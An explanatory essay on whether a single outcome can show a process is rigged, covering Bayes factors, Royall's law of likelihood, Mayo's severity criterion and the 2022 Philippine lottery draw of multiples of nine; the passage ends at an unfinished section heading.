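# Reasoning from a sample of one: can a single outcome show that a process is rigged?

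## What does it take to tell chance from a fixed result?

Reasoning from a sample of one means drawing a conclusion about a process from a single outcome. Philosophers, probability theorists and statisticians have all worked on the problem, which is much the same whether the outcome is a coin toss, a lottery draw, a medical test or a universe fit for life. Somebody sees one result and has to decide whether it came about by chance, often with no way to run the process again and check.

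Suppose a stranger offers an even bet on a coin, calls heads, tosses once and wins. The result is compatible with both a fair coin, which lands heads half the time, and a two-headed coin, which always does. The loser still has some reason to suspect a two-headed coin, because it is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads.

### Three explanations for one result

The most ordinary explanation for an outcome is honest chance, a process whose outcomes have fixed probabilities that nobody manipulates. An ordinary coin toss comes close to this. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 flips for *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* and found that coins landed more often on the side that faced up before the toss. A bettor who can't see the starting side can't use this tendency, so we can still treat heads as an even chance here.

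The loser worries that the process is rigged, meaning that someone has biased it to make some outcomes more likely than they would be by chance. The coin may have two heads, or the stranger may have learned to control the toss.

People tend to overlook that a fair coin can also produce a long run of heads if somebody tosses it many times. The illusionist Derren Brown once flipped ten heads in a row on television and told viewers that he had influenced each flip. *The Derren Brown Coin Flipping Scam*, a school mathematics exercise from NRICH, explains that he had filmed himself flipping for about ten hours until he got ten heads in a row, then broadcast only the last ten flips. The chance of getting ten heads in ten flips is 1 in 1,024, but someone who keeps flipping until it happens needs 2,046 flips on average, which anyone with enough patience could do.

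Many tries make it likely that a run of ten heads will turn up somewhere, but they don't change the probability of any particular toss. If the stranger had already lost the same bet to twenty other people that evening, the coin would still have had an even chance of landing heads on the twenty-first toss. A loser who concludes from that one head that there must have been earlier tosses commits what philosophers call the inverse gambler's fallacy.

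### Probabilities before and after

A probability is a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly so), and it always depends on assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with cards in *The probabilistic turn* (2015). The probability that the first card dealt is the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is standard and the dealer deals at random, but 1 if all fifty-two cards are aces of spades. Likewise, each rival explanation of the stranger's toss is a set of assumptions that gives heads its own probability.

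Two events are independent when one occurring leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Their independence is a fact about coins that logic alone does not guarantee. Sober imagines a world in which half of all coins have two heads and half have two tails. If you toss a randomly chosen coin from that world twice, each toss has a 1/2 probability of heads, but the probability of two heads is also 1/2, not 1/4, because a coin that lands heads once must have two heads.

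The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the outcome is taken into account. It can draw on experience, such as a count of the coins in a bag, how common a disease is, or a rough sense of how many strangers in bars carry trick coins. In that last case it is more accurate to give a range than a single figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, upper and lower limits on how much more plausible one hypothesis is than another are often enough.

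The other ingredient is the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call this the hypothesis's likelihood, which is confusing because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary English. Sober illustrates the difference with the hypothesis that gremlins are bowling in your attic. If they are, you will very probably hear noise up there, so the hypothesis has a high likelihood when you hear noise. But it is still improbable that there are gremlins in your attic.

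The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of a rival. For the stranger's toss, a two-headed coin lands heads with probability 1 and a fair coin with probability 1/2, so the ratio is 2 in favour of the two-headed coin.

Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, ties these quantities together. Its most convenient version uses odds, that is, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another:

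posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with H₁ and H₂ for the two hypotheses, E for the outcome, and a vertical bar for "given":

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The "posterior" odds are the odds once the outcome is known. The proof starts from two expressions for the probability that H₁ and E are both true, P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) and P(E) × P(H₁ | E), which must be equal. Dividing this equation by the matching one for H₂ cancels P(E). This helps because P(E), the overall probability of the outcome, is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate.

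In the formula, an outcome changes the odds between the two hypotheses only through the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H₁, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. If H₂ is the denial of H₁, it follows that an outcome supports a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists this test among the theorem's consequences.

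Whether a hypothesis predicted the outcome is a poor substitute for this test, though people often use it. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand on one hypothesis and one in a million on another. Neither hypothesis predicts the outcome, but it favours the first by a thousand to one. It is also a mistake to favour a hypothesis because it accounts for the outcome perfectly when a rival does just as well. If Brown could really steer a coin, a film of ten heads was practically certain. It was also practically certain if he meant to keep flipping until he got ten heads in a row and show only those flips. The likelihood ratio between those two accounts is about 1, so a viewer needs some reason other than the film to prefer either.

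### A bag of 10,000 coins

A bag of 10,000 coins illustrates the theorem. Of these, 9,999 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random, without inspecting it, and tosses it once, and it lands heads.

Before the toss, the odds that the coin is the trick one are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 2, as with the stranger, so after the coin lands heads the odds are 2 to 9,999. The probability of holding the trick coin has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,001, or just under 1 in 5,000, so the coin is still almost certainly fair.

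Now let the same coin land heads ten times running. Given that the coin is fair, the tosses are independent, and so they are given that it is the trick one. That is the condition under which the ratios for the separate tosses can simply be multiplied. Ten factors of 2 make 1,024, the odds become 1,024 to 9,999, and the probability of the trick coin is 1,024 in 11,023, or about 9 per cent. The programmer Hakan Kjellerstrand, in *One rigged coin in Racket.Gamble*, works through this puzzle, which had appeared on the social network X, and carries it on to longer runs. With the early rows filled in from the same formula, the figures are:

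| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 45% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.1% |

Many people find the 9 per cent hard to believe, since a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries. But if all 10,000 coins were flipped ten times each, nearly ten of the 9,999 fair ones would, on average, land heads every time by luck, along with the one trick coin. So somebody whose coin has just landed heads ten times has one of about eleven such coins, ten of which are fair. The trick coin becomes the better guess only at the fourteenth head, when the likelihood ratio first exceeds the 9,999 to 1 odds against having picked it.

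The bag example is simple because everybody knows the bag contains only two sorts of coin. If it instead held 9,998 fair coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, a single head would still double the probability of the always-heads coin. But it would also rule out the always-tails coin, so the probability that the coin is rigged in either direction would stay at exactly 2 in 10,000. A rigged coin of unknown type is as likely to land heads as a fair one, so the likelihood ratio between "rigged" and "fair" is 1. A head is evidence of rigging only for someone who has a reason to expect rigging in favour of heads. The loser of the bet has such a reason, since the stranger called heads and stood to gain from it.

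Outside the bag example, nobody gives us a full list of the possibilities. The hypothesis that the process was not honest covers every way of cheating, including some that nobody has thought of. The probability of the outcome under that hypothesis is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. According to *Inductive Logic*, the likelihoods of such open-ended hypotheses can almost never be calculated, so Bayes' theorem can rank the explanations someone has formulated, but a better one may be missing from the list.

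### Some evidence and enough evidence

One head is evidence that the coin from the bag is the trick one, but it almost certainly isn't. In many arguments about luck and cheating, one person defends the first claim and another defends the second, although the two claims are compatible.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirmation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* records as "firmness" and "increase in firmness". A hypothesis is firm when its probability is high. An outcome increases its firmness when it raises that probability, even if it remains low. The likelihood ratio determines whether the probability rises, but whether it ends up high also depends on the prior.

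The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* includes a standard medical example. Joe is a randomly chosen member of a population in which 3 per cent use heroin. He tests positive on a test that correctly identifies 95 per cent of users and 90 per cent of non-users. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 to 0.10, or 9.5, which is fairly strong evidence. It raises the probability that Joe uses heroin from 3 per cent to about 23 per cent, so he is still probably not a user. Someone who reads the positive result as proof has committed the base-rate fallacy, which the encyclopedia attributes to treating the increase in evidence as if it were the total.

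Trained researchers also confuse the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, with the posterior odds. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, advice for users of a statistics program, lists this among the persistent misinterpretations of Bayesian results. The guidelines add that a proponent and a sceptic who agree on what each hypothesis predicts should shift their odds by the same factor, though they may end up with different odds. Suppose one onlooker thinks that 1 in 100 strangers offering such bets carries a two-headed coin and another thinks that half of them do. After the single head, the first should put the chance of a two-headed coin at about 2 per cent and the second at about 67 per cent. That difference comes entirely from what they believed about strangers before the toss.

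Bayes' theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's prior from their judgments. Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp point out in *Bayesian models of inductive learning* that five heads in a row seem like a coincidence to most people, while ten begin to look suspicious. If a person finds a fair coin and a trick coin equally likely after between ten and twenty heads in a row, their prior odds on a trick coin must have been between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

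Some statisticians and philosophers, whom Sober calls likelihoodists, decline to put a number on the prior. They report only the likelihood ratio, because people with different starting opinions can agree on it. This means they never conclude that the coin is probably rigged. The ratio also doesn't penalise a hypothesis made to fit the outcome, such as that the deck consists of fifty-two copies of whatever card has just been turned over. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (Error Statistics, 2014) treats this as a fatal flaw.

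More data usually strengthens a weak case. Sober gives the example of Susan, a patient whose prior probability of tuberculosis is 1 in 1,000 and who takes a test with a likelihood ratio of 48. One positive result raises the probability to less than 5 per cent. A second, independent of the first given her actual state of health, raises it to about 70 per cent. The loser of the bet could also collect more data by asking for the coin and tossing it another twenty times. If the stranger has already left with it, the loser has only the one head, with its likelihood ratio of 2, and any prior beliefs about strangers.

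## How much can one toss or one card tell you?

The loser of the bet got a likelihood ratio of 2 by suspecting a two-headed coin. Suspecting a milder bias gives a smaller ratio. If a coin lands heads with probability θ, the likelihood ratio between it and a fair coin after one head is θ divided by 1/2, or 2θ. That ratio is 1.2 for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and 1.8 for one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Because θ can't exceed 1, a single head never favours a biased coin over a fair one by more than 2 to 1.

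A single toss can count far more heavily against a hypothesis than for it. If the stranger's coin had landed tails, that would have ruled out a two-headed coin.

### Biased, but which way?

Many suspicions are vaguer than the loser's. Somebody may think a coin is biased without having any idea whether it favours heads or tails. Suppose a biased coin has θ either somewhat above 1/2, at 1/2 + d, or equally far below it, at 1/2 − d, and that both are equally probable. The probability that a biased coin lands heads is then the average of the two:

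P(heads | biased) = ½ × (½ + d) + ½ × (½ − d) = ½

The d cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 1 no matter how strong the bias is. The bag with one always-heads coin and one always-tails coin is the case where d is 1/2.

We can reach the same result without arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks any bias toward heads is as likely as an equal bias toward tails. If a head made them think bias more probable, a tail would have to do so by the same amount. Since the coin must land one way or the other, they could then raise their estimate without tossing it, which makes no sense. So neither result can raise their estimate.

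One head does change how likely the coin is to favour heads rather than tails. Suppose 80 per cent of coins are fair, 10 per cent land heads six times in ten and 10 per cent land tails six times in ten. After one head, the chance that the coin is fair is still 80 per cent, but the chance that it favours heads rises from 10 to 12 per cent and the chance that it favours tails falls from 10 to 8 per cent. The chance that the next toss lands heads rises from 50 to 50.4 per cent.

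Thomas Bayes dealt with a completely unknown θ by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Ben Lynn, who retells the argument in *Bayes' Ball Statistics*, describes how Bayes pictured it. Someone throws a ball onto a table, and the place where it stops sets θ. They then keep throwing a second ball and count a success whenever it lands on a chosen side of the first. To find the probability that the first throw of the second ball succeeds, we average θ over all its possible values:

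P(heads | unknown bias) = ∫₀¹ θ dθ = ½

So the ratio is 1 again. On a graph, the uniform prior is a flat line of height 1. After one head it becomes a sloping line of height 2θ, which is 0 at θ = 0, 2 at θ = 1, and still 1 at θ = 0.5, the value for a fair coin. The probability that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 was 10 per cent before the toss and is still 10 per cent after it (0.55² − 0.45²). Lynn calculates that 12 heads in 20 tosses raise this probability to over 25 per cent.

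The statistician Harold Jeffreys turned this feature into a requirement. According to *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* (2012), Jeffreys held that a sample of minimal size should logically be unable to tell two hypotheses apart, and that statisticians should choose their priors so that the ratio is 1. Getting a ratio of 1 therefore depends on what they assume about the alternatives to a fair coin. If the loser of the bet suspects only rigging towards heads, and thinks every θ from 1/2 to 1 is equally probable for a rigged coin, the average probability of heads is 3/4 and one head favours rigging by 1.5 to 1.

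### What one head does to the forecast

Under a uniform prior, one head leaves the coin no more suspect than before but shifts the forecast for the next toss a good deal. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the general formula, the rule of succession. After m heads and n tails, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

If all values of θ, the coin's probability of heads, are equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after a single head. The 2/3 is the average of θ under the updated density 2θ, ∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ.

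The same head can move the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3 without being evidence of bias, because a uniform prior gives no weight to exact fairness. Someone who adopts this prior is already certain that the coin is at least slightly biased, and the head is only evidence about the direction. Someone who thinks it equally probable that the coin is exactly fair or has an unknown bias should, after one head, forecast another with probability 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. Lynn admits that for a coin that looks and feels fair, a prior concentrated around 1/2 might be better, and then one toss hardly changes the forecast.

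A cruder method is to estimate θ by the observed frequency. After one head in one toss, that estimate is 1, which would mean the coin always lands heads. Lynn points out that the rule's estimate of 2/3 is closer to the truth unless θ is above 5/6. Under the uniform prior, the probability that θ is above 5/6 after one head is only 11/36.

A second toss is different because it can match the first or not. With a uniform prior on the coin's chance of heads, the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. For a fair coin it is 1/4, so two heads favour unknown bias over fairness by 4 to 3. If the second toss lands tails instead, the probabilities are 1/6 and 1/4, which favours fairness by 3 to 2.

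A coin of unknown bias lands heads n times in a row with probability 1/(n + 1), compared with 1/2ⁿ for a fair coin. The table compares this with the probability for a two-headed coin.

| Heads in a row | Two-headed against fair | Unknown bias against fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 49,932 |

The figures on the right are those in the middle column divided by n + 1, because the kind of bias to look for was not specified in advance. This division is decisive after one toss but hardly matters after twenty. *The Ghost of Statistics Past* gives an example with eleven equally probable values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Twenty heads in a row reduce the probability of a fair coin from 1/11 to less than one in a million. A particular sequence of twelve heads and eight tails raises it to more than 1/4, though a fair coin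 is equally likely to produce either sequence.

### Royall's trick deck

A single card can be much stronger evidence than a single toss, because an ordinary deck has 52 possible outcomes and a coin has two. In an example from *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), you hold a deck that is 90 per cent likely to be ordinary and 10 per cent likely to consist of 52 aces of spades. You draw a card at random and get an ace of spades. The trick deck was certain to produce that card and the ordinary deck had a 1 in 52 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 52. The odds on the trick deck rise from 1:9 to 52:9, which raises its probability to about 85 per cent.

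Few people would find this troubling, because the example named the trick deck before the draw. But if you shuffle an ordinary-looking deck without suspecting a trick and draw the ace of spades, is that also strong evidence that all 52 cards are aces of spades?

In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), the statistician Richard Royall argued that drawing a single ace of diamonds can be evidence that a deck is rigged. He relied on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking formulated in 1965. Under this law, an outcome favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) separates this weak version from a strong one, which adds that the likelihood ratio measures how much the outcome favours the hypothesis. Royall accepted the strong version, so for him the card favours a trick deck containing only aces of diamonds over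 an ordinary deck by 52 to 1. A comment under *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) gives his recommended cut-offs for calling one hypothesis better supported than another as 8 to 1 and 32 to 1, and 52 to 1 exceeds both.

If the card had been the seven of clubs, it would have favoured a deck of 52 sevens of clubs just as strongly. So by this law, any card drawn from an ordinary deck is strong evidence for some trick deck over an ordinary one. Royall admitted that this "seems unfair". The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the passage in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), along with a more general complaint by the statistician George Barnard. Barnard wrote in 1972 that, whatever happens, there is always a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

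### Royall's distinction between evidence and belief

Royall saw no need to change the law of likelihood. He distinguished three questions: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another. The likelihood ratio applies only to the third. If you still think the deck is ordinary after the draw, you must have thought a trick deck too improbable beforehand for a ratio of 52 to 1 to change your mind, as with the ten heads from the coin in the bag. Royall also noted that the ratio compares two hypotheses, so it is not evidence against the ordinary deck taken alone.

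This keeps the law consistent but doesn't answer what most people who turn up a card want to know, which is whether the deck is rigged. "Rigged" covers many different decks, and Royall's law applies only to simple hypotheses, which give every outcome a definite probability. "Some trick deck or other" is a composite hypothesis, made up of several simple ones. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) proposes an extension, as researchers often have to choose between composite hypotheses. For the deck, an extension would need a way to combine the 52 trick decks. Using whichever deck best fits the card would give the ratio of 52 again. Averaging over the decks would require weights, which would look very much like the prior probabilities that likelihoodists want to avoid.

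Some people sympathetic to the law of likelihood accept this limit. In a comment on Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt–as an account of evidence*, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger wrote that compelling intuitions lead to the law, but that hypotheses tailored to the data show that likelihoods alone cannot provide a good rule for what to believe.

Hacking eventually rejected his own law. He imagined two problems with the same likelihood ratio, one about the serial number on a captured tank and one about measuring the width of a grating, and had no inclination to call the evidence equally strong in both. If he was right, a ratio of 52 for a card and a ratio of 52 for a medical test need not be equally strong evidence, and the strong version of the law fails even if the weak one holds.

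In the same discussion, Michael Lew defended the law by arguing that it compares only hypotheses within a single statistical model, such as different values of θ for one coin. Barnard's hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did is not part of any such model, he argued, so the law does not apply to it. *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing', `evil demon'* (2015) makes the same argument and traces the restriction to earlier statements of the law. Another commenter asked what would stop someone from enlarging the model to include Barnard's hypothesis. Lew replied that a model large enough to contain that hypothesis would have nothing left to compare it with.

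That may be a good answer to Barnard, but I don't see how it removes the trick deck.

A list of 53 decks, one ordinary and 52 that each repeat a different card, is a valid model that gives every possible draw a definite probability. In this model, drawing the ace of spades is still 52 times as likely with the deck made up only of that card as with the ordinary deck.

### Spreading the prior over 52 decks

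In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW!*, Mayo observes that there are basically two ways to supplement a bare comparison of likelihoods. Bayesians bring in other hypotheses, with prior probabilities. The other way is to bring in other outcomes that might have occurred.

Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that the deck is a trick deck, but that it could equally well repeat any of the 52 cards. The probability of drawing the ace of spades from a trick deck of unknown type is then

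P(ace of spades | some trick deck) = 1/52 × 1 + 51/52 × 0 = 1/52

An ordinary deck also gives the drawn card a probability of 1/52, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a trick deck stays at 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the coin of unknown bias, which has two possible directions instead of 52. The probability of the ace-of-spades deck has risen from about 0.2 per cent to 10 per cent, as Royall's ratio of 52 requires, but all of that increase came from the other 51 trick decks, which the card has ruled out.

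*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) discusses the same puzzle with a ten of diamonds. It argues that the evidence is equally strong whether or not somebody mentioned the special deck before the draw, because we could have listed all the possible decks in advance. That is correct when comparing one particular trick deck with an ordinary one. But the draw raises the probability of trickery from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent if the whole 10 per cent was on that deck, and leaves it at 10 per cent if it was spread evenly over 52 trick decks, one for each card.

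Trick decks needn't be spread evenly across the 52 cards. If half of all trick decks are aces of spades and the rest are divided equally among the other 51 cards, drawing an ace of spades favours "some trick deck" by 26 to 1 and raises its probability from 10 to 74 per cent. Any other card has a ratio of about 0.51 and lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. So a Bayesian with real information about trick decks will sometimes become more suspicious and sometimes less. If the deck is ordinary, the ratio averages 1 over the 52 possible draws, so Royall's worry about always finding strong evidence against an ordinary deck disappears.

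The Bayesian reply keeps Royall's ratio for each particular trick deck. Its weakness is that it depends on the prior. An even spread is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about card tricks, but the calculation can't show whether that spread is right. Two people who divide their suspicions differently will draw different conclusions from the same card.

### Mayo's objection

Mayo prefers to consider the other outcomes that might have occurred. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. The severity of a test depends on how often the same procedure would give a favourable result by mistake.

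If someone says "this deck is all aces of spades" before drawing a card, the draw is a fairly severe test of the claim, because an ordinary deck has only a 1 in 52 chance of producing that card. If the person instead draws first and then proposes that the deck consists entirely of whatever card appeared, even an ordinary deck will always give a likelihood ratio of 52 in favour of a trick deck. Mayo concludes that the severity of this second test is 0. She calls such hypotheses "Gellerized", after Uri Geller, who tended to find ways to explain his results in tests of extrasensory perception.

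Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, pointed out that if someone fixes two hypotheses in advance, the chance of getting a likelihood ratio of r or more in favour of the false one is at most 1/r. For the ace-of-spades deck, that limit is 1/52. Mayo replies that this protection weakens as the number of hypotheses grows, and that with 52 trick decks to choose from there is none.

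Mayo objects to Royall's advice to rely on a low prior. A hypothesis has the same prior whether someone proposed it before or after seeing the data, but she thinks the evidence is better when the hypothesis came first. She also doubts that people can rely on their own beliefs to reject bad hypotheses, because an explanation made up afterwards is often very convincing. She cites the physician Ben Goldacre, who found that medical journals were publishing trials that had changed which outcomes they reported once the data came in, and that some editors defended this because they trusted their own judgment. Above all, she thinks the problem is that drawing one card and then fitting a deck to it could never have shown the trick-deck hypothesis to be wrong, whether or not that hypothesis is believable.

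A Bayesian can account for timing by treating the prediction itself as evidence. When a stranger names the ace of spades and then draws it, the announcement matters because someone who knew the deck would be much more likely to name the right card than someone who was guessing. This requires no special rule about when people think of hypotheses, but it works only if the announcement carries information. Suppose a sceptic picks a possible trick deck at random, writes it on a slip of paper and then happens to draw the matching card. For the Bayesian, the probability of trickery is the same as it would be without the slip. For Mayo, however, the sceptic's hypothesis has passed a test that it would not have passed if the sceptic had thought of it after the draw.

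Lynn attacks the distinction with an example from Aubrey Clayton's book on statistical fallacies. Detectives use the evidence at a murder scene to identify a suspect, and no judge would throw that evidence out because the police had not named the suspect beforehand. But Mayo allows some hypotheses formed after seeing the data. Her example is trying keys until one opens a lock, where the search does no harm because a wrong key would not have turned. Similarly, a fingerprint at the scene will usually fail to match an innocent person, so a match is informative even if the police found the suspect by searching for one. The trick deck is different because whichever card appears, some deck would match it.

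Mayo's approach is also limited because it assesses how well someone has tested a claim but doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. The person who names the ace of spades and draws it has run a fairly severe test, but if only one deck in a million is a trick deck, this one is still almost certainly ordinary. In the comments on *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Mayo accepts that how well a claim has been tested can differ from how believable it is, and says that she may believe or even know a claim while rejecting a particular test of it as terrible evidence. She also allows that other information can make up for a test's poor support of a claim.

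If you draw a single unexplained ace of spades and have no information about trick decks, neither Mayo nor the Bayesian takes the card as a reason to think the deck is rigged. Royall does call it strong evidence for one particular deck, made up entirely of aces of spades, but he would not expect you to believe you have that deck either. If the deck is still on the table, turning over one more card will show whether it is that deck or an ordinary one, because an ordinary deck has no second ace of spades.

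## When does a remarkable outcome point to rigging?

The ace of spades and the seven of clubs are equally likely to be drawn from an ordinary deck, but the ace looks more suspicious. Similarly, in a lottery where players pick six numbers from 1 to 55, an honest draw gives each of the 28,989,675 possible combinations the same chance. Woodcock (2022), in *433 people win a lottery jackpot*, points out that 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54 are exactly as likely to come up as 1, 18, 19, 28, 30 and 46, although many people would think the second set more likely.

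An outcome's improbability alone is not evidence against chance. Whatever combination comes up had a chance of about one in 29 million. If that were a reason to doubt a draw, we would have to doubt every draw, including the honest ones.

### Improbable outcomes and surprising ones

The philosopher Roger White, borrowing an account from Paul Horwich, separates outcomes that are merely improbable from outcomes that are also surprising. If a monkey hits typewriter keys at random, every string of twenty characters is equally improbable. Gibberish would not attract attention, but an English sentence would make most people wonder whether somebody had trained the monkey or tampered with the typewriter.

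White also compares somebody winning a lottery with a billion players to somebody winning three lotteries in a row. If each of the three has a thousand players and everyone holds one ticket per lottery, a given player's chance of winning all three is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. That is the same as the chance of winning the big lottery, but only the triple win would make the police suspect rigging.

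On Horwich's account, an outcome is surprising if it is improbable given what we took the circumstances to be, and some rival view of the circumstances, itself not wildly improbable, would make it much more probable. For example, somebody might well train a monkey to type a sentence, which would make it far more likely to type one, but hardly anybody would train it to type one particular string of gibberish.

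Likelihood ratios support the same conclusion about the two lotteries. If somebody fixed the billion-player lottery and we have no idea for whom, the chance that this player wins is still one in a billion, so the ratio is 1. If the same thousand people enter all three small lotteries and somebody fixes all three for one of them, the chance that this particular person wins all three is 1 in 1,000, compared with one in a billion by luck, so the ratio is a million to one in favour of a fix.

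Whether an outcome is surprising in this sense depends on what you know. If the monkey's gibberish is the keeper's computer password, the keeper should be astonished, but a visitor who doesn't know the password has no reason to be.

Rigging can be a better explanation than chance even if it was very improbable beforehand, provided the likelihood ratio is large enough. For example, if the prior odds of rigging are one to a million, it is still the better explanation if it makes the outcome a billion times more probable than chance does.

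### The Philippine draw of 1 October 2022

On 1 October 2022 the Philippine Charity Sweepstakes Office, the state lottery agency, drew 9, 45, 36, 27, 18 and 54 in its Grand Lotto. These are the first six multiples of nine. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *433 bettors bag P236-million Grand Lotto jackpot*, 433 winners shared the prize, each receiving 545,245.24 pesos before a 20 per cent tax. The Daily Tribune (2022) reported that the Senate minority leader, Aquilino Pimentel III, described the result as "strange and unusual" and planned to call for an investigation.

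One way to describe the pattern in the numbers is that they are evenly spaced. If the gap between neighbouring numbers is d, the lowest number can be anything from 1 to 55 − 5d. That allows 50 combinations with a gap of 1, 45 with a gap of 2, and so on down to 5 with a gap of 10, for a total of 275. The chance that an honest draw is evenly spaced is therefore 275 in 28,989,675, or 1 in 105,417. The Grand Lotto draws three times a week, so it should produce such a set about once in 680 years.

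The strength of the evidence for rigging depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares that figure with the probability that a rigged draw would produce these numbers.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who had been asked about the odds, made this point in a blog post that October. He wrote that "what are the odds of this happening?" is the wrong question, though it is easy to answer. A better question is how probable an alternative to an honest draw has become, which nobody can calculate exactly. Tao imagined one person who trusts the lottery and puts the odds at 99 to 1 against rigging, and a cynic who puts them at 1 to 1. How much the draw should change either person's view depends on what results a rigged lottery would tend to produce.

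Tao then considered several rival explanations. The most extravagant was a cult that worships multiples of nine, regards 1 October as its holiest day and controls the lottery. The cult would have been certain to produce the numbers, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is 28,989,675. Prior odds of 1 to 99 on the cult would therefore rise to nearly 300,000 to 1 in its favour. But nobody had any reason to think the cult was nearly that probable before the draw. If the odds on it were one in a trillion then, they are still about 1 in 34,500 afterwards.

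A more believable rival explanation is that corrupt officials chose the winning numbers at random in advance and told their friends. They would have been as likely as an honest machine to pick six multiples of nine, so the ratio is 1 and the draw is no evidence of this fraud. If they had also rejected any combination that looked suspicious, the ratio would fall below 1, and the draw would count against that kind of fraud.

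Tao also considered a machine with a fault that makes it select only unusual patterns. The draw does support this hypothesis, but how strongly depends on how many patterns count as unusual. If only the 275 evenly spaced sets do, the likelihood ratio is 105,417. If some 29,000 sets do, it is about 1,000. But a machine with that fault should have kept producing patterns. As Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* explains, the next draw, on 3 October, showed no obvious pattern, which practically refutes the hypothesis. A fault that lasted a single night would still fit, but that is a narrower claim and needs a lower prior.

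Tao warned that vague accusations make it easy to switch claims partway through an argument. An accuser starts with a broad claim that many listeners find plausible, such as that corrupt people run the lottery, then explains the numbers with a much narrower one, such as that corrupt people arranged for multiples of nine. This combines the high prior of the broad claim with the high likelihood of the narrow one, though neither claim has both.

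### What would a cheat have chosen?

Tao's examples leave a gap between officials who choose at random and a cult that can choose only one set. To fill it, let r be the probability that a cheat would fix the draw on an evenly spaced set, and suppose that the cheat would be equally happy with any of the 275. The probability of exactly these six numbers is then r/275 if the draw was rigged and 1/28,989,675 if it was honest, so

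likelihood ratio = 105,417 × r

The table applies this to Tao's trusting person and cynic.

| Chance that a cheat picks an evenly spaced set | Likelihood ratio for rigging | Trusting person, starting at 1% | Cynic, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,054 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 | 52% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5 | 10% | 91% |
| 1 in 105,417 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |

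The draw can be evidence of cheating even if few cheats would choose a pattern. If one cheat in a thousand would choose an evenly spaced set, the trusting person should already think rigging slightly more likely than not. To treat the numbers as evidence that the lottery is fair, you have to believe that fewer than 1 in 100,000 cheats would choose such a set, and nobody has survey data on how lottery cheats choose numbers.

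We do have an argument from motive. The Grand Lotto divides its jackpot equally among the winning tickets, so a cheat who wants the money should avoid any combination that other people are likely to play. A sole winner on 1 October would have collected all 236 million pesos. A cheat who fixed the draw on the multiples of nine would have given up more than 99 per cent of that and attracted a Senate inquiry.

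*Send in the clowns*, an opinion column in The Manila Times, makes the same argument and adds a practical difficulty. Betting closes about an hour before the draw, so a conspirator would have had to leak the numbers to hundreds of people and then force the machine to produce them. According to the column, anyone who could do that would more plausibly have arranged for a single winner.

This makes r very small for a greedy cheat. The reasoning applies less to a prankster, or to someone who wanted to embarrass the lottery office, because they would have liked a conspicuous pattern. The argument against these explanations has to be that such people rarely get control of a lottery machine.

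Some people on social media suggested that the winners were relatives or political allies who knew the numbers in advance. Someone rigging the draw to reward several hundred allies would have accepted a split jackpot, but would have had no reason to choose a combination that strangers would also play.

### Why 433 tickets matched

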